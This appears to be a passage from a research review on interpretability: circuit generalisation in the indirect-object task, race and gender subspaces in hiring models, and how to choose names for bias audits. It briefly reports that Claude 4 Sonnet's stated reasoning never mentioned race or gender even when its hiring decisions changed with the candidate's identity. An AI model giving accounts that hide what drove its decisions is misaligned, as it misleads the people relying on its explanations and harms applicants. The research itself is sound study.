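Some changes to the sentence leave most of the circuit intact. Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, added a clause that repeats the right name. In their example, John and Mary go to the store, "Mary was happy", and the model must predict who John gives a drink to. Another version mentioned Mary a third time. The simple rule for IOI is to drop any repeated name, which here rules out both John and Mary. GPT-2 small still scored "Mary" above "John", though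 by a smaller margin than before, and the original 26-head circuit did so by a larger margin than the full model.

| Mentions of the right name | Logit difference, full model | Original circuit | New circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| One (the ordinary task) | 3.48 | 3.12 | – |
| Two | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.62 |
| Three | 1.23 | 3.17 | 0.97 |

The original circuit does so well because researchers' test removes some of the information that works against the right answer. In the full model, some heads detect that "Mary" repeats as well as "John". The circuit includes the duplicate-token heads only at the second "John", so ablation removes what they detect at the second "Mary". The S-inhibition heads then receive a signal to suppress "John" and much less of the competing signal to suppress "Mary".

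Nainani and colleagues then used Wang and colleagues' method to look for new circuits. The new circuits had the same 26 heads and all 110 of the original connections. They also had ten extra connections when "Mary" occurred twice and 20 when the name occurred three times, all carrying information from the extra mentions. With three mentions, the new circuit comes far closer to the full model than the original does. With two, it is only slightly closer, and it falls below the full model, whereas the original is above it.

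This is good evidence that the model can use the same heads for a somewhat different problem. It is weaker evidence about new names, because the experiment changed how often names occur but kept the same kind of names.

### Names against letters

Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, came closer to changing the kind of name. They made several variants of IOI, found a circuit for each, and tested it on the others. One variant replaced the names with letters. Its prompts begin "When Person X and Person Y went to the store" and end "Person X gave a drink to Person", and the right answer is "Y".

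The table shows how much of the model's performance each circuit recovered when it could keep 5% of the model's connections.

| Model | Name prompts: name circuit, letter circuit | Letter prompts: letter circuit, name circuit | Overlap of the two circuits |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 73%, 60% | 83%, 56% | 0.30 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 90%, 79% | 92%, 78% | 0.38 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 93%, 66% | 84%, 76% | 0.39 |

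(The overlap is the number of connections in both circuits divided by the number in either.)

In all three models, each circuit did clearly worse on the other kind of prompt than the circuit found for that kind. The overlaps between the circuits are also low, though an overlap of 1 shouldn't be expected even for circuits from the same variant. When Rai and colleagues split one variant's prompts in half and found a circuit for each half, the overlap was 0.58.

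The letter prompts differ from the ordinary prompts in format as well as in names. In the letter prompts, the word "Person" appears three times before its final occurrence, followed first by "X", then by "Y" and then by "X" again. Induction heads, which help a model continue repeated phrases, may therefore favour "X" after the final "Person", even though "X" is the wrong answer. The ordinary prompts lack this pattern. A circuit for the letter prompts may need extra connections to counteract the repetition, even if the model processes "X" and "Mary" in the same way.

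Changes that kept the names also affected transfer. Across the three models, Rai and colleagues made 21 comparisons between IOI variants, including passive sentences, three-person sentences and different name orders. The circuits worked in both directions in three comparisons, in one direction in 14, and in neither direction in four. Three of those four were the comparisons of names with letters.

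One variant added a clause that repeats the right name, much like Nainani and colleagues' prompts. In GPT-2 small, transfer between these prompts and ordinary ones worked in only one direction, which looks less like full reuse. The fixed size of the circuits may be part of the reason, because a circuit limited to 5% of the connections has to drop some to add others. The transfer test also penalizes a circuit only for scoring below the full model, so a circuit that outscores the model, as the original one did when "Mary" occurred three times, would pass.

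Rai and colleagues also tested a dataset that was half IOI sentences and half prompts to continue a repeated list, such as "David Mary John Sam Rachel". Both tasks use the same sort of names, but GPT-2 small has quite different circuits for them. The mixed dataset still produced a single circuit that worked for both tasks. Of its connections, 39% appear only in the IOI circuit, 32% only in the list circuit, and 27% in both.

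The same could happen with names. If GPT-2 small used one mechanism for common names and another for rare ones, a circuit found with a balanced list could contain both, and a high score would not show this. If rare names made up only a small part of the list, the circuit might leave out part of their mechanism. In the mixture experiment, the score on IOI was 88% of its usual value when IOI made up 30% of the prompts, and reached its full value at 40%.

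### One circuit per prompt

Researchers can avoid this kind of averaging by finding a separate circuit for each prompt. In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) did this for 3,000 IOI prompts, 100 for each combination of 15 wordings and two name orders. Their method starts from the heads that directly affect the answer. It identifies which signals from earlier components made each head attend where it did, then does the same for the heads that sent those signals. It doesn't need an altered sentence, so the choice of replacement names can't influence the result.

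Franco and colleagues then grouped the circuits by how many signals they shared. In GPT-2 small, the circuits fell into two clear groups according to whether the right name came first or second in the sentence. In Pythia-160M, a model of about the same size, the circuits grouped by wording instead. Gemma-2 2B showed neither pattern clearly, and the researchers suggest that its circuits depend on finer details of the prompt.

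Those details could include names, but also objects and places, and the analysis doesn't separate them. For GPT-2 small, the names varied within both groups of prompts. If the kind of name mattered as much as the order of the names, the circuits would probably have grouped by kind of name too. A smaller effect could easily exist without producing a separate group.

Franco and colleagues also traced circuits only for prompts that the model answered correctly. This excludes the prompts on which Zhang and colleagues found the largest differences between circuit and model. If some names cause errors because the model processes them unusually, the comparison omitted many of the relevant prompts.

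Names might matter through a signal in the individual circuits that seems to mean "proper noun". In "While Justin and Daniel were working at the house, Daniel gave a snack to", five MLPs and one first-layer attention head add this signal to "Justin". A matching signal at the final "to" then helps the name movers attend to "Justin". The first-layer head is not one of the 26 heads in Wang and colleagues' circuit. Its contribution may survive mean ablation because every replacement sentence also contains English first names.

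A name that is also an ordinary word, such as Hope or Will, might receive a weaker proper-noun signal, so the name movers would attend to it less. None of these studies tested this. Franco and colleagues also regard the labels for the signals as only suggestive. A language model generated each label from text in which the signal was strong.

### Names of several tokens

Zhang and colleagues used only single-token names, as did Wang and colleagues. This keeps token positions lined up when a method averages over many sentences.

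Some automated methods don't need this alignment, because they add up each connection's effects over the whole sentence, regardless of position. Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025) showed in *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* that this can make a connection look unimportant when it raises the right answer's score at one position and lowers it at another, because the two effects cancel. They ranked the connections in GPT-2 small for IOI with and without this cancellation, and 17.1% of the top 1% were different. Repeating the ranking on different samples of prompts changed only 3.9%.

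Their alternative is to divide every sentence into spans, each with a particular role. In their example, "war" and "Black Plague" can both be the subject of a sentence and count as one position, even though the second has more tokens. The method then works as follows:

1. Estimate the effect of every connection at every token.
2. Add up the effects within each span.
3. Average these totals over the sentences.
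4. Choose the circuit from the averages, and apply it to all the tokens in each span.

A span can hold one or more tokens, so a one-token "Emily" and a two-token "Emilee" could both fill the place of the first name, and the rest of the sentence would still line up. In Haklay and colleagues' tests on GPT-2 small and Llama-3-8B, position-aware circuits matched each model's IOI answers with far fewer connections than circuits that ignored position. The results are for the task as a whole, so they don't show whether the method works equally well for longer names.

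Even with spans, an altered sentence must have as many tokens as the original, and the logit of a single token can't distinguish Emilee from Emilio. Adding up effects within a span could also bring back the cancellation problem on a smaller scale if a connection has opposite effects at "Emi" and "lee".

### Circuits for different groups of names

None of the studies reviewed here compared circuits for names grouped by ethnicity, gender, frequency or token length. The closest is another experiment by Haklay and colleagues, which looked for the components behind gender bias in Llama-3-8B. The prompts were sentences like "The doctor offered apples to the nurse because she had too many of them", and the model had to say whom "she" referred to. The experiment used only cases where the model chose the wrong person because of a stereotype. The sentences contain occupations and pronouns instead of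 names, and the experiment did not compare the resulting circuit with one for men.

The sensitivity to name order, wording and objects doesn't show that circuits differ between demographic groups. An order effect applies to Lakisha and Emily alike if each comes first equally often. Franco and colleagues also found that a multilingual model, mGPT, uses partly different signals for IOI sentences in English, Spanish, French and Portuguese. But translation changes the words around the names, so we can't infer from this whether the model would process José differently from Joe in an English sentence.

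Good average scores don't rule out a difference between groups either. Suppose Black women's names make up 3% of a list, roughly their share after a one-token filter in BERT if the list started out balanced. If GPT-2 small made errors equally often for every group, one of these names would be the right answer in about 27 of Zhang and colleagues' 884 errors. A circuit that reproduced none of these 27 errors would lose less than 0.03 percentage points of agreement with the model over the full 100,000 prompts.

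## Can the demographic signal in a name be isolated inside a model?

Researchers who study IOI want names to work as interchangeable labels, but some interpretability work studies what a name suggests, such as gender. In 2023, two researchers outlined a circuit that helps GPT-2 small choose a gendered pronoun for the subject of a rhetorical question. For example, the model should continue "Mary is a great friend, isn't" with "she", but use "he" if the name is John. Chintam, Beloch and colleagues (2023) compared three methods for finding the components behind gender bias in the same model, then fine-tuned only those components to reduce the bias.

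More recent studies change an applicant's name to measure how much a model's decision depends on it, then use the same change to look for the activations that produce this dependence.

### Searching for a race subspace

Nguyen and Tan (2025), in *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*, gave two small models, Gemma 2B and LLaMA 3.2 3B, short invented profiles of university and job applicants and had them answer "Yes" or "No" to each. A university applicant's profile listed a grade average and the number of clubs and recommendation letters, and only the first name suggested race. In one sample, Gemma admitted 62% of applicants with White names and 50% of those with Black names, while LLaMA hired 83% of applicants with Asian names and 50% of those with White names. These gaps are weak evidence about models in general, because Nguyen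 and Tan needed a bias to explain and looked for prompts on which the models treated the groups differently.

At each position in the prompt, Gemma's activation is a list of 2,048 numbers, or a point in a 2,048-dimensional space. A property like race may be spread over many of these numbers, which also encode other properties. Distributed alignment search (DAS) looks for a subspace, a set of directions in this space, that encodes the property. The method draws on causal abstraction, a theory of when a simple algorithm faithfully simplifies a network's computation, set out in *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025).

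One of Nguyen and Tan's examples shows how the search works:

1. Take two profiles. Scott applies to Harvard with a grade average of 3.46, eight clubs and two letters. Deandre applies to Northwestern with 1.61, no clubs and one letter.
2. Give Scott's application the name Deandre and record the answer. The model admits Scott but rejects the same application from Deandre, so "No" is the answer to reproduce.
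3. Run the model on the two original profiles and save the activation at the same layer and position in each.
4. Choose a candidate subspace. Replace the part of Scott's activation that lies in it with the same part of Deandre's.
5. Let the model finish its computation, and compare its answer with the one from step 2.
6. Adjust the subspace to make the desired answer more probable, and repeat with about 2,000 pairs of profiles.

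If *P* is the operation that keeps only the part of an activation inside the subspace, step 4 replaces Scott's activation *H*(Scott) with

*H*′ = *H*(Scott) − *P H*(Scott) + *P H*(Deandre).

The right subspace transfers the effect of Deandre's name without that of his grades.

Interchange accuracy is the share of test pairs for which the answer in step 5 matches the one in step 2. Nguyen and Tan balanced the pairs so that guessing would be right about half the time. At the last position in the prompt, Gemma's interchange accuracy reached 85% for admissions and 84% for hiring, and LLaMA's reached about 72%. At the name itself, Gemma's was at most 66%. Nguyen and Tan suspect it was lower there because names differ in length, so their positions don't line up.

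### Averaging out the signal

To reduce the bias, Nguyen and Tan replaced the part of each activation in the subspace with its average over applicants of all four races. For each profile, they took the standard deviation of the model's four decisions, one per race, counting "Yes" as 1 and "No" as 0. The bias score is the average of these standard deviations across profiles, multiplied by 100. A profile contributes 0 if all four decisions agree, 43 if one differs and 50 if they split evenly, so Gemma's score of 13.54 for admissions means the decision depended on the name for about 30% of profiles. The score also counts changes in decisions that favour no group overall.

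| Model and task | Asian | Black | Latino | White | Bias score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, admissions | 58.0% | 49.8% | 51.8% | 62.0% | 13.54 |
| – after averaging | 59.5% | 62.8% | 61.8% | 57.5% | 5.75 |
| Gemma, hiring | 63.8% | 62.0% | 62.3% | 69.5% | 8.55 |
| – after averaging | 66.0% | 67.5% | 67.3% | 66.0% | 5.31 |
| LLaMA, admissions | 56.0% | 51.3% | 51.5% | 50.5% | 14.20 |
| – after averaging | 50.0% | 52.8% | 54.8% | 56.0% | 9.58 |
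| LLaMA, hiring | 83.0% | 65.8% | 78.8% | 50.0% | 26.79 |
| – after averaging | 19.8% | 68.8% | 54.5% | 84.5% | 37.84 |

(The percentages are acceptance rates.)

Averaging worked fairly well for Gemma. For LLaMA's hiring decisions, it turned a large advantage for Asian names into a much larger one for White names. If the subspace held all the name information the model used, averaging would have made the four rates equal. The rest of the activation must therefore still carry information about the names, and that information has the opposite effect.

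A low bias score can also be misleading, because a model that rejects everyone gets a perfect score of 0. When Nguyen and Tan removed the subspace instead of averaging over it, Gemma's score for admissions fell to 2.60, but in hiring it rejected everyone. Some instructions to be fair had the same result, but a simple request not to discriminate raised Gemma's admissions score from 13.54 to 19.60.

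### Other tasks, formats and explicit race

If the subspace encodes race in general, it should also work on other prompts. Nguyen and Tan tested the subspace they had found with Gemma's admissions prompts in three new settings. They compared averaging over it with removing 500 random dimensions and with averaging the entire activation. Brackets show the change in the overall acceptance rate, in percentage points.

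| New setting | Original bias score | Race subspace averaged | Random dimensions removed | Entire activation averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring | 7.28 | 2.67 (+4) | 3.95 (+6) | 20.67 (−38) |
| Profile as a bulleted list | 9.50 | 3.11 (−37) | 6.52 (+23) | 15.19 (−8) |
| Race stated, no name | 22.32 | 4.83 (+21) | 23.03 (−5) | 5.05 (+16) |

Averaging over the race subspace appeared to succeed only in hiring, where removing random dimensions worked nearly as well. The published acceptance rates are all multiples of 0.25 percentage points, which suggests 400 profiles. If so, the decision originally depended on the name for about 60 profiles, compared with about 23 after averaging over the race subspace and 34 after removing random dimensions. With the bulleted list, averaging lowered the score largely because Gemma then rejected almost everyone. When race was stated outright, averaging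 the entire activation worked about as well as averaging the subspace.

Interchange accuracy transferred even less well, and Nguyen and Tan conclude that the models represent race differently in different settings. They point out that reducing bias is easier, because a method only has to disturb the signal, while an interchange has to replace it with a specific value. A lower bias score is therefore weak evidence that a subspace encodes race.

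Gemma responds differently to names like Scott or Molly than to the word "White", which is a further reason for doubt. It accepted 62% of applicants with White names but only 19% of those whom the prompt described as White, far below its rate for any other group.

### What the search can absorb

Nothing in the search refers to race. Step 2 changes the name, so the search rewards a subspace for carrying anything about the name that affects the decision. If rarity, token length or perceived class affects the model's decision, a subspace that includes those effects will reproduce the model's answers more often than one that carries only the group signal. High interchange accuracy is therefore good evidence that the subspace contains much of the name's effect on the decision. Calling it a race subspace requires information equivalence, just as a name audit does.

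That assumption is doubtful for these names, because Nguyen and Tan did not match them on frequency or token length. The White names include Jack, Jane, Scott and Hunter, which are common words in English text, while the Black names include Lakeshia, Shalonda and Tanesha, which are probably rarer and more likely to be split into several tokens. GPT-4 supplied the Asian names, which include both one-word names (Haruto, Linh) and two-word names (Li Wei, Ming Hao). A search could distinguish many of these names without using anything about race.

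The subspaces are also large enough to encode other features. Three dimensions are enough to represent four races as separate points, but Gemma's subspace has 500 dimensions and LLaMA's has 1,000. Nguyen and Tan found that smaller subspaces reduced bias better but required more training examples. They tested on new profiles but don't report holding out any names, so the subspaces may also encode quirks of individual names.

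### Realistic hiring prompts

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tested larger models on real IT résumés, to which they added names and pronouns. Every prompt contained one of four instructions against bias. On a short prompt, four open models treated the groups almost equally, with gaps of less than 2 percentage points. Gaps of up to 12 points appeared when Karvonen and Marks added details such as a company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. With these details, the models consistently favoured Black candidates over White ones and women over men.

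The gaps depended on details of the prompt in ways that would be hard to predict. With Meta's description of its culture in the prompt, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured Black candidates by 6 to 9 points when they answered only "Yes" or "No". Asking for brief reasoning before the answer removed the gap, but it returned when the prompt also required candidates to be in the top 10%. Deleting the passages that praise a broad range of perspectives made little difference, although they might have encouraged the models to favour minorities.

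The models' stated reasons did not reveal the bias. For 63 résumés, Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the candidate's identity, and its reasoning never mentioned race or gender. In one case it accepted Tamika Williams and rejected Todd Baker on the same résumé. Its reasoning listed the government and military background as a possible concern for both candidates, but described Williams's skills as transferable.

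The gaps may have grown partly because the models accepted fewer candidates, not only because the prompt was more realistic. The four open models accepted 86% to 95% of candidates on the short prompt but only 40% to 83% on the realistic one. A model that accepts nearly everyone makes few borderline decisions, so high acceptance rates on the short prompt could have hidden some of the bias.

### Editing one direction per trait

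Karvonen and Marks then tried to remove the bias from inside the open models. They didn't estimate the race and gender directions from the résumés. Instead they used a separate set of short decision scenarios about matters such as hiring and credit, which a language model had written and in which names signalled the person's group. For race, the procedure was:

1. Run the model on the scenarios with White and with Black names, and average each group's activations in every layer, over all token positions.
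2. Subtract one average from the other. Divide each number in the result by its standard deviation, and scale the whole list to length 1. This gives a direction *u*.
3. Find the midpoint *b* between the two groups' average positions along *u*.
4. While the model reads a résumé, move every activation to *b* along this direction, at every token and in every layer.

An activation *v* then becomes

*v*′ = *v* − (*v* · *u* − *b*)*u*.

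If the White scenarios average 4 along *u* and the Black ones 2, the edit sets every activation to the midpoint, 3, along *u* and leaves all other directions unchanged. Karvonen and Marks did the same for gender. Editing a single direction per trait in each layer reduced the gaps to below 2.5 points in every test, and usually below 1. The transfer from short invented scenarios to real résumés was much better than Nguyen and Tan found.

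The edits had some drawbacks. The table shows scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and the share of candidates accepted on the realistic prompt.

| Model | MMLU before and after | Accepted before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.9%, 79.8% | 39.7%, 32.9% |
| Gemma-2 27B | 75.7%, 75.2% | 79.6%, 79.3% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 77.3%, 76.2% | 83.1%, 86.7% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 73.2%, 69.5% | 53.5%, 67.0% |

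Correcting bias can't fully explain the increase in Gemma-3 12B's acceptance rate, though Karvonen and Marks attribute the changes in acceptance mainly to it. Raising a disadvantaged group to the other group's rate increases the overall rate by half the gap. Even if the race and gender gaps were both 12 points, closing them this way would add only about 12 points, but the edit added 13.5. The edit seems to have made the model more lenient in general.

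A difference between averages can absorb a confound as easily as a search can. Suppose the group signal moves an activation along a direction *a*, and each extra token in the name moves it along another direction *e*. If the groups differ by Δ*g* in the signal and by Δ*t* in average token length, then the difference between their averages is

Δ*g* · *a* + Δ*t* · *e*.

An edit along this combined direction brings the groups' averages together (setting aside the rescaling in step 2). It would shrink the gap even if the model's decisions depended only on token length. Applicants benefit either way, but a successful edit doesn't show that race caused the gap.

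The best evidence that these directions capture more than properties of names comes from résumés without names. Karvonen and Marks added membership of the alumni network of either a historically Black college (Howard or Morehouse) or a mostly White one (Georgetown or Emory). The models favoured candidates from the historically Black colleges, and intervening on the directions estimated from names removed most of this gap too. The rarity or token length of a first name can't explain this result. As Karvonen and Marks acknowledge, the colleges may also differ in prestige, so the directions could still mix race with class. Their main results also lack a comparison with random directions, which accounted for much of the apparent transfer to hiring in Nguyen and Tan's study.

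### A direction for expertise

Researchers can also isolate a trait that should matter to an employer and check whether names affect how the model represents it. In *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, Fuentes and Mueller (2026) built a direction for expertise from sentences in which the speaker is an expert, such as "I've studied this topic in depth for years", and sentences in which the speaker is a beginner. These sentences contain no names, so differences between names can't distort the direction itself. They score a person's expertise by how far the model's activation lies along this direction at the end of the text.

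The direction does influence hiring decisions. Pushing Gemma-2-2B's activations along it raised the share of candidates hired from 49.6% to 74.6%, and pushing them the other way lowered it to 24.8%. Fuentes and Mueller also report that a person's group can change the expertise score even when the model's outputs show no difference. Most of their evidence comes from career questions in which the user states a race, gender or income level outright.

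They make the same claim about hiring, where only names distinguished the groups, but their figures don't support it. Gemma-2-2B's average scores were 34.94 for Black women, 35.05 for Black men, 34.91 for White women and 35.07 for White men. An appendix reports no significant group differences in expertise scores for any of the three models. Hiring rates didn't differ significantly either, though with 111 résumés the margin of error for each of Gemma-2-2B's rates was about 9 points. Names may have had little effect because models often fail to infer race from them, or because names influence these decisions through something other than expertise.

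### A direction that works only when patched

Even with perfectly matched names, a search like DAS can find a direction that changes the model's answer when a researcher patches it, although the model doesn't normally use that direction. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) call this an interpretability illusion in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*

They illustrate it with a tiny network that turns an input *x* into three internal values, (*x*, 0, *x*). The output is twice the second value plus the third, so it equals *x*. Only the third value carries the input to the output. The first varies with the input but is disconnected from the output. The second is dormant because it is always 0, although changing it would change the output.

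Suppose a researcher patches from a run with input 5 into a run with input 1. The internal values are (5, 0, 5) and (1, 0, 1). Copying the third value gives (1, 0, 5) and an output of 5. The researcher could also patch along the direction that combines the first two values equally. This copies their sum, which is 5, but leaves the difference between them at 1. The values become (3, 2, 1), and the output is again 5, since 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The patch produces this output without changing the third value, which normally carries the input. The information came from the disconnected first value and affected the output through the normally dormant second value.

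Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 small. They used DAS to look for a single direction that encodes which of the two names in an IOI sentence comes first. They searched in an MLP that contributes little to the IOI circuit, and in the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output. They patched between sentences that differed only in the order of the names. In the table, a reduction of 100% means the model no longer prefers the right name on average, and a larger reduction means it prefers the wrong name.

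| What they copied | Reduction in logit difference | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| Entire MLP activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| Direction found in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| – without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Entire residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Direction found in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| – without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

Copying the MLP's entire activation slightly strengthened the model's preference for the right answer, but copying just one direction from it removed almost half of that preference. Most of this effect disappeared without the part of the direction that can't influence the MLP's output. The direction in the residual stream, by contrast, lost little of its effect without the part that the name movers ignore. Makelov and colleagues could also find an effective direction after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers,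 so finding one in the MLP is little evidence of what it has learned.

### The reply

Wu, Geiger and colleagues, several of whom developed DAS, reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024). Activations naturally vary in some directions that later parts of the network ignore, and the researchers see no reason why a faithful representation should avoid those directions. If a direction has a disconnected part, they consider that a fact about how the network represents information.

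They also argue that the test can reject a faithful direction, but their example depends on patching with a shortened vector. In the tiny network, they take the direction of the third value, remove its disconnected part and patch along what remains. For inputs 1 and 5, they get an output of 1.8 instead of 5. Makelov and colleagues' procedure uses vectors of length 1, which give an output of 5, so the faithful direction passes. The misleading direction also passes, because only one direction in this network affects the output, and the faithful and misleading directions both reduce to it once their disconnected parts are removed. The test therefore can't separate the two cases in the network meant to illustrate them.

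The other dispute is over how much the MLP result matters. Wu and colleagues regard an interchange accuracy of 4% as a failure to find anything, because GPT-2 small gets about 92% of these sentences right. Makelov and colleagues had argued that a component can matter even if it changes few answers by itself, because three components with effects of this size could change the answers together. When Wu and colleagues repeated the search, they obtained about 4% in the MLP and 70% in the residual stream, so the two teams largely agree on where the signal is. Atticus Geiger is an author of both the reply and the conference version of the original paper, *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* by Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024).

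### From name order to race

Nguyen and Tan's subspaces are less exposed to this problem than the direction in the MLP. They searched the residual stream, as Makelov and colleagues recommend, and their interchange accuracy was 72% to 85%, compared with 4% for the MLP direction. But the problem may still affect their result for LLaMA's hiring decisions, where averaging over the race subspace reversed the bias and made it larger. Makelov and colleagues describe their misleading direction as one of a pair whose effects normally cancel, so changing only one produces an effect the model wouldn't otherwise show. Something similar would explain the LLaMA result, but nobody has tested this.

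Karvonen and Marks's directions should be less prone to this problem. A dormant direction has about the same value for both groups, so it contributes almost nothing to the difference between the groups' averages. Their method also avoids searching for whatever changes the answer, and it is this search that can lead DAS to combine a disconnected direction with a dormant one.

Makelov and colleagues also had an advantage that studies of race lack. To change which name comes first, they reversed the order of Mary and John, so both sentences contained the same names, with the same frequency, token length and associations. Changing the race that a name suggests requires a different name, which changes those features too. Makelov and colleagues tested their directions on names that the search had not used, and found that training DAS on only a few names can cause overfitting. But a subspace found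 by substituting names could work on new names, and be one that the model really uses, and still partly encode how rare those names are.

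## How should names be chosen and controlled?

If nearly all the Black names in a study are rarer than the White ones, no later analysis can fully separate race from rarity. Researchers therefore have to choose names that separate the two before they collect any answers. Auditors and circuit researchers can share most of the procedure, but they want the names to vary in different features and need to check different things afterwards.

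### The question comes first

An auditor who wants to know whether people called Lakisha fare worse than people called Emily should sample names roughly in proportion to how many people have them. The auditor shouldn't match them on rarity, token length or anything else, because real applicants' names differ in these ways too. An auditor who wants to know whether a model responds to race needs Black and White names of equal frequency and token length, and must decide whether to match them on class as well. A circuit researcher who wants to explain how a model handles repeated names in general needs names of every kind, because a circuit found with one kind may work only for that kind.

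*Compared to What?* (Yang, Levy and colleagues, 2026) gives a formal reason to be this specific. Any edit that changes a trait also changes the wording, and many different edits can express the same trait, so "the effect of gender" has no single value until the researcher specifies which edits count. A researcher can define the change more narrowly, check that the effect is stable across many versions of it, or average over versions and compare the result with the effect of harmless edits. For names, crossing narrows the change, a long list tests stability, and placebo swaps serve as the harmless edits.

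### Building a crossed set

A crossed set of names includes every combination of the chosen features. For example, two groups, two token lengths and two frequency bands make eight combinations, or cells, and each cell needs its own names. A matched set instead pairs each Black name with a White name of similar frequency and token length. Either design can remove a confound. A crossed set can also show how much the confound matters, while a matched set may vary too little to do so.

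A researcher could build one as follows:

1. Start from a large list of names with known bearers. Drop names that are very rare or that no single group dominates, as An and Rudinger did.
2. Count each name's tokens with the tokenizer of the model under test, in the exact form the name will take in the prompt.
3. Estimate how often the name occurs in text, not how many people have it. If the model's training text is public, count there.
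4. Sort the names into cells, using narrow frequency bands.
5. Remove names that bring one famous person to mind. The model can help with this: if it strongly expects "Trump" after "my best friend, Donald", drop Donald.
6. Compare the cells on human ratings of class, age and origin from the rated-name databases, and remove the names that make the cells differ most.
7. Choose the final names at random from those left in each cell, before seeing how the model responds to any of them.

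Auditors should leave class out of step 6 if they count it as part of race. Class, age and origin matter less for IOI, but both names in a sentence should come from the same cell so that the right and wrong answers have the same token length and similar frequency. Two-token names also need different first tokens, unless the researcher scores whole names.

Psychologists have more experience with this kind of selection. *Stimulus Sampling Reimagined* (2025) describes the usual choice of materials in psychology experiments as "unsystematic, undocumented, and irreproducible". It proposes that researchers sample randomly within categories, using a procedure others can repeat, and disclose on a form how they chose their materials. The *LexOPS* software can automate some of the selection by generating word lists that cross some properties and match others. Its developers tested it by trying to reproduce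 the designs of four published studies. The same approach should work for names if the researcher supplies the ratings and token counts.

Human ratings may not be enough for step 6, because a model can associate a name with different traits than people do. Morla and colleagues had two models rate whether people with the names in their benchmark were born abroad. For Hispanic names, one model answered yes in 70% of its ratings and the other in 100%, compared with at most 10% for Black and White names. An auditor should therefore also collect ratings from the model under test, in separate sessions from the audit.

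### Many names or many prompts?

Suppose an audit has *k* names per group and runs *m* prompts with each name. Let *s* be the standard deviation of the names' true average scores within a group, and *e* the standard deviation of the remaining noise from one prompt to the next. A group's average then contains the average of *k* name effects, with variance *s*²/*k*, and the average of *km* noise terms, with variance *e*²/(*km*). The gap is the difference between two such averages, so its variance is

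2(*s*²/*k* + *e*²/(*km*)).

Extra prompts shrink only the part that contains *m*. With *s* = 0.1, *e* = 1 and 2,000 prompts per group, the results are:

| Names per group | Prompts per name | Standard error of the gap |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,000 | 0.105 |
| 5 | 400 | 0.071 |
| 10 | 200 | 0.055 |
| 40 | 50 | 0.039 |
| 200 | 10 | 0.033 |

A true gap of 0.1 would be smaller than one standard error with 2 names, but about 2.6 standard errors with 40. Running ten times as many prompts with the same 2 names would lower the standard error only from 0.105 to 0.100. Using more than 40 names would lower it only slightly at this number of prompts, because most of the remaining error comes from the prompts.

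The formula assumes that the names are independent draws and that the noise is independent across prompts. If all the names on a list share another feature, such as perceived class, the formula doesn't count that feature's influence as error. Two thousand prompts made from twelve résumés aren't independent. If a model's response to race varies from résumé to résumé, the auditor needs many résumés as well as many names. Using the same résumés for both groups cancels differences in résumé quality out of the gap, so *e* covers only the remaining variation.

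Simonsohn (2025), in *Stimulus Plots*, argues that experiments don't always need dozens of items, and that five to ten carefully chosen ones can be more than enough in many situations. On this view, making sure that the items have an effect for the reason the researcher has in mind matters more than making them representative of all the items left out. This is compatible with the formula, which measures only precision. But Wells and Windschitl, in *Stimulus Sampling and Social Psychological Experimentation*, point out that using too few items also threatens the claim that an experiment manipulated the intended concept at all. With one name per group, researchers can't tell an effect of the group from an effect of the name, and Morla and colleagues say that even five names per group aren't enough to separate them.

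The number of names needed depends on *s*, which an auditor seldom knows in advance. If the spread were as small as Vohra and Ravikiran estimated, a handful of names would be enough. However, they used only five names per group, and a small pilot with many names and few prompts would give a more reliable estimate.

However many names an audit uses, it should report a result for each one. Simonsohn recommends plotting these results in order, next to the spread expected from chance alone if every item had the same true effect. In one published study with 20 pairs of scenarios, this plot showed that nearly half the pairs had not produced the effect the average suggested. In an audit, it would show whether a lower average for Black names comes from most of them scoring slightly lower or a few scoring much lower.

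### When a cell is nearly empty

One-token names are scarce for some combinations of race and gender. With GPT-2's tokenizer, An and Rudinger easily found 30 for White men and 30 for White women, but only 10 for Asian women, 9 for Hispanic men and 8 for Hispanic women. Adding names to the larger groups does little to compensate. With *s* = 0.1 and no prompt noise, comparing 8 names with 30 gives a standard error of 0.040, and even unlimited names in the larger group would lower it only to 0.035.

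When a group has few names with a given combination of traits, researchers can keep those names and accept a wide confidence interval, or drop the combination and limit their claim to combinations that have names from both groups. A looser definition of the group would supply more names, but the added names would signal the group more weakly if, for example, only 40% of the people who have them were Hispanic.

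Names that fit a rare combination may also be unusual in other ways. With BERT's tokenizer, for example, an audit that uses only one-token names leaves out about 92% of Black women's names, and those it keeps are among the most frequent in text. *Controlling Nuisance Variables by Using a Matched-Groups Design* (Breaugh and Arnold, 2007) lists poor generalisation as one of three limits of matching. Another is "systematic unmatching", which means that matching groups on one feature can make them differ more on others.

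Their third limit, regression toward different means, arises because researchers match on imperfect measurements. Suppose White names average 4 on a log10 frequency scale and Black names average 3, and that a fifth of the variation within each group is measurement error. If a researcher selects names from both groups that measure 3.5, their true values will on average lie a fifth of the way back toward their own group's average, at 3.6 for the White names and 3.4 for the Black names. The White names are then still about 1.6 times as frequent, even though the measured frequencies are equal.

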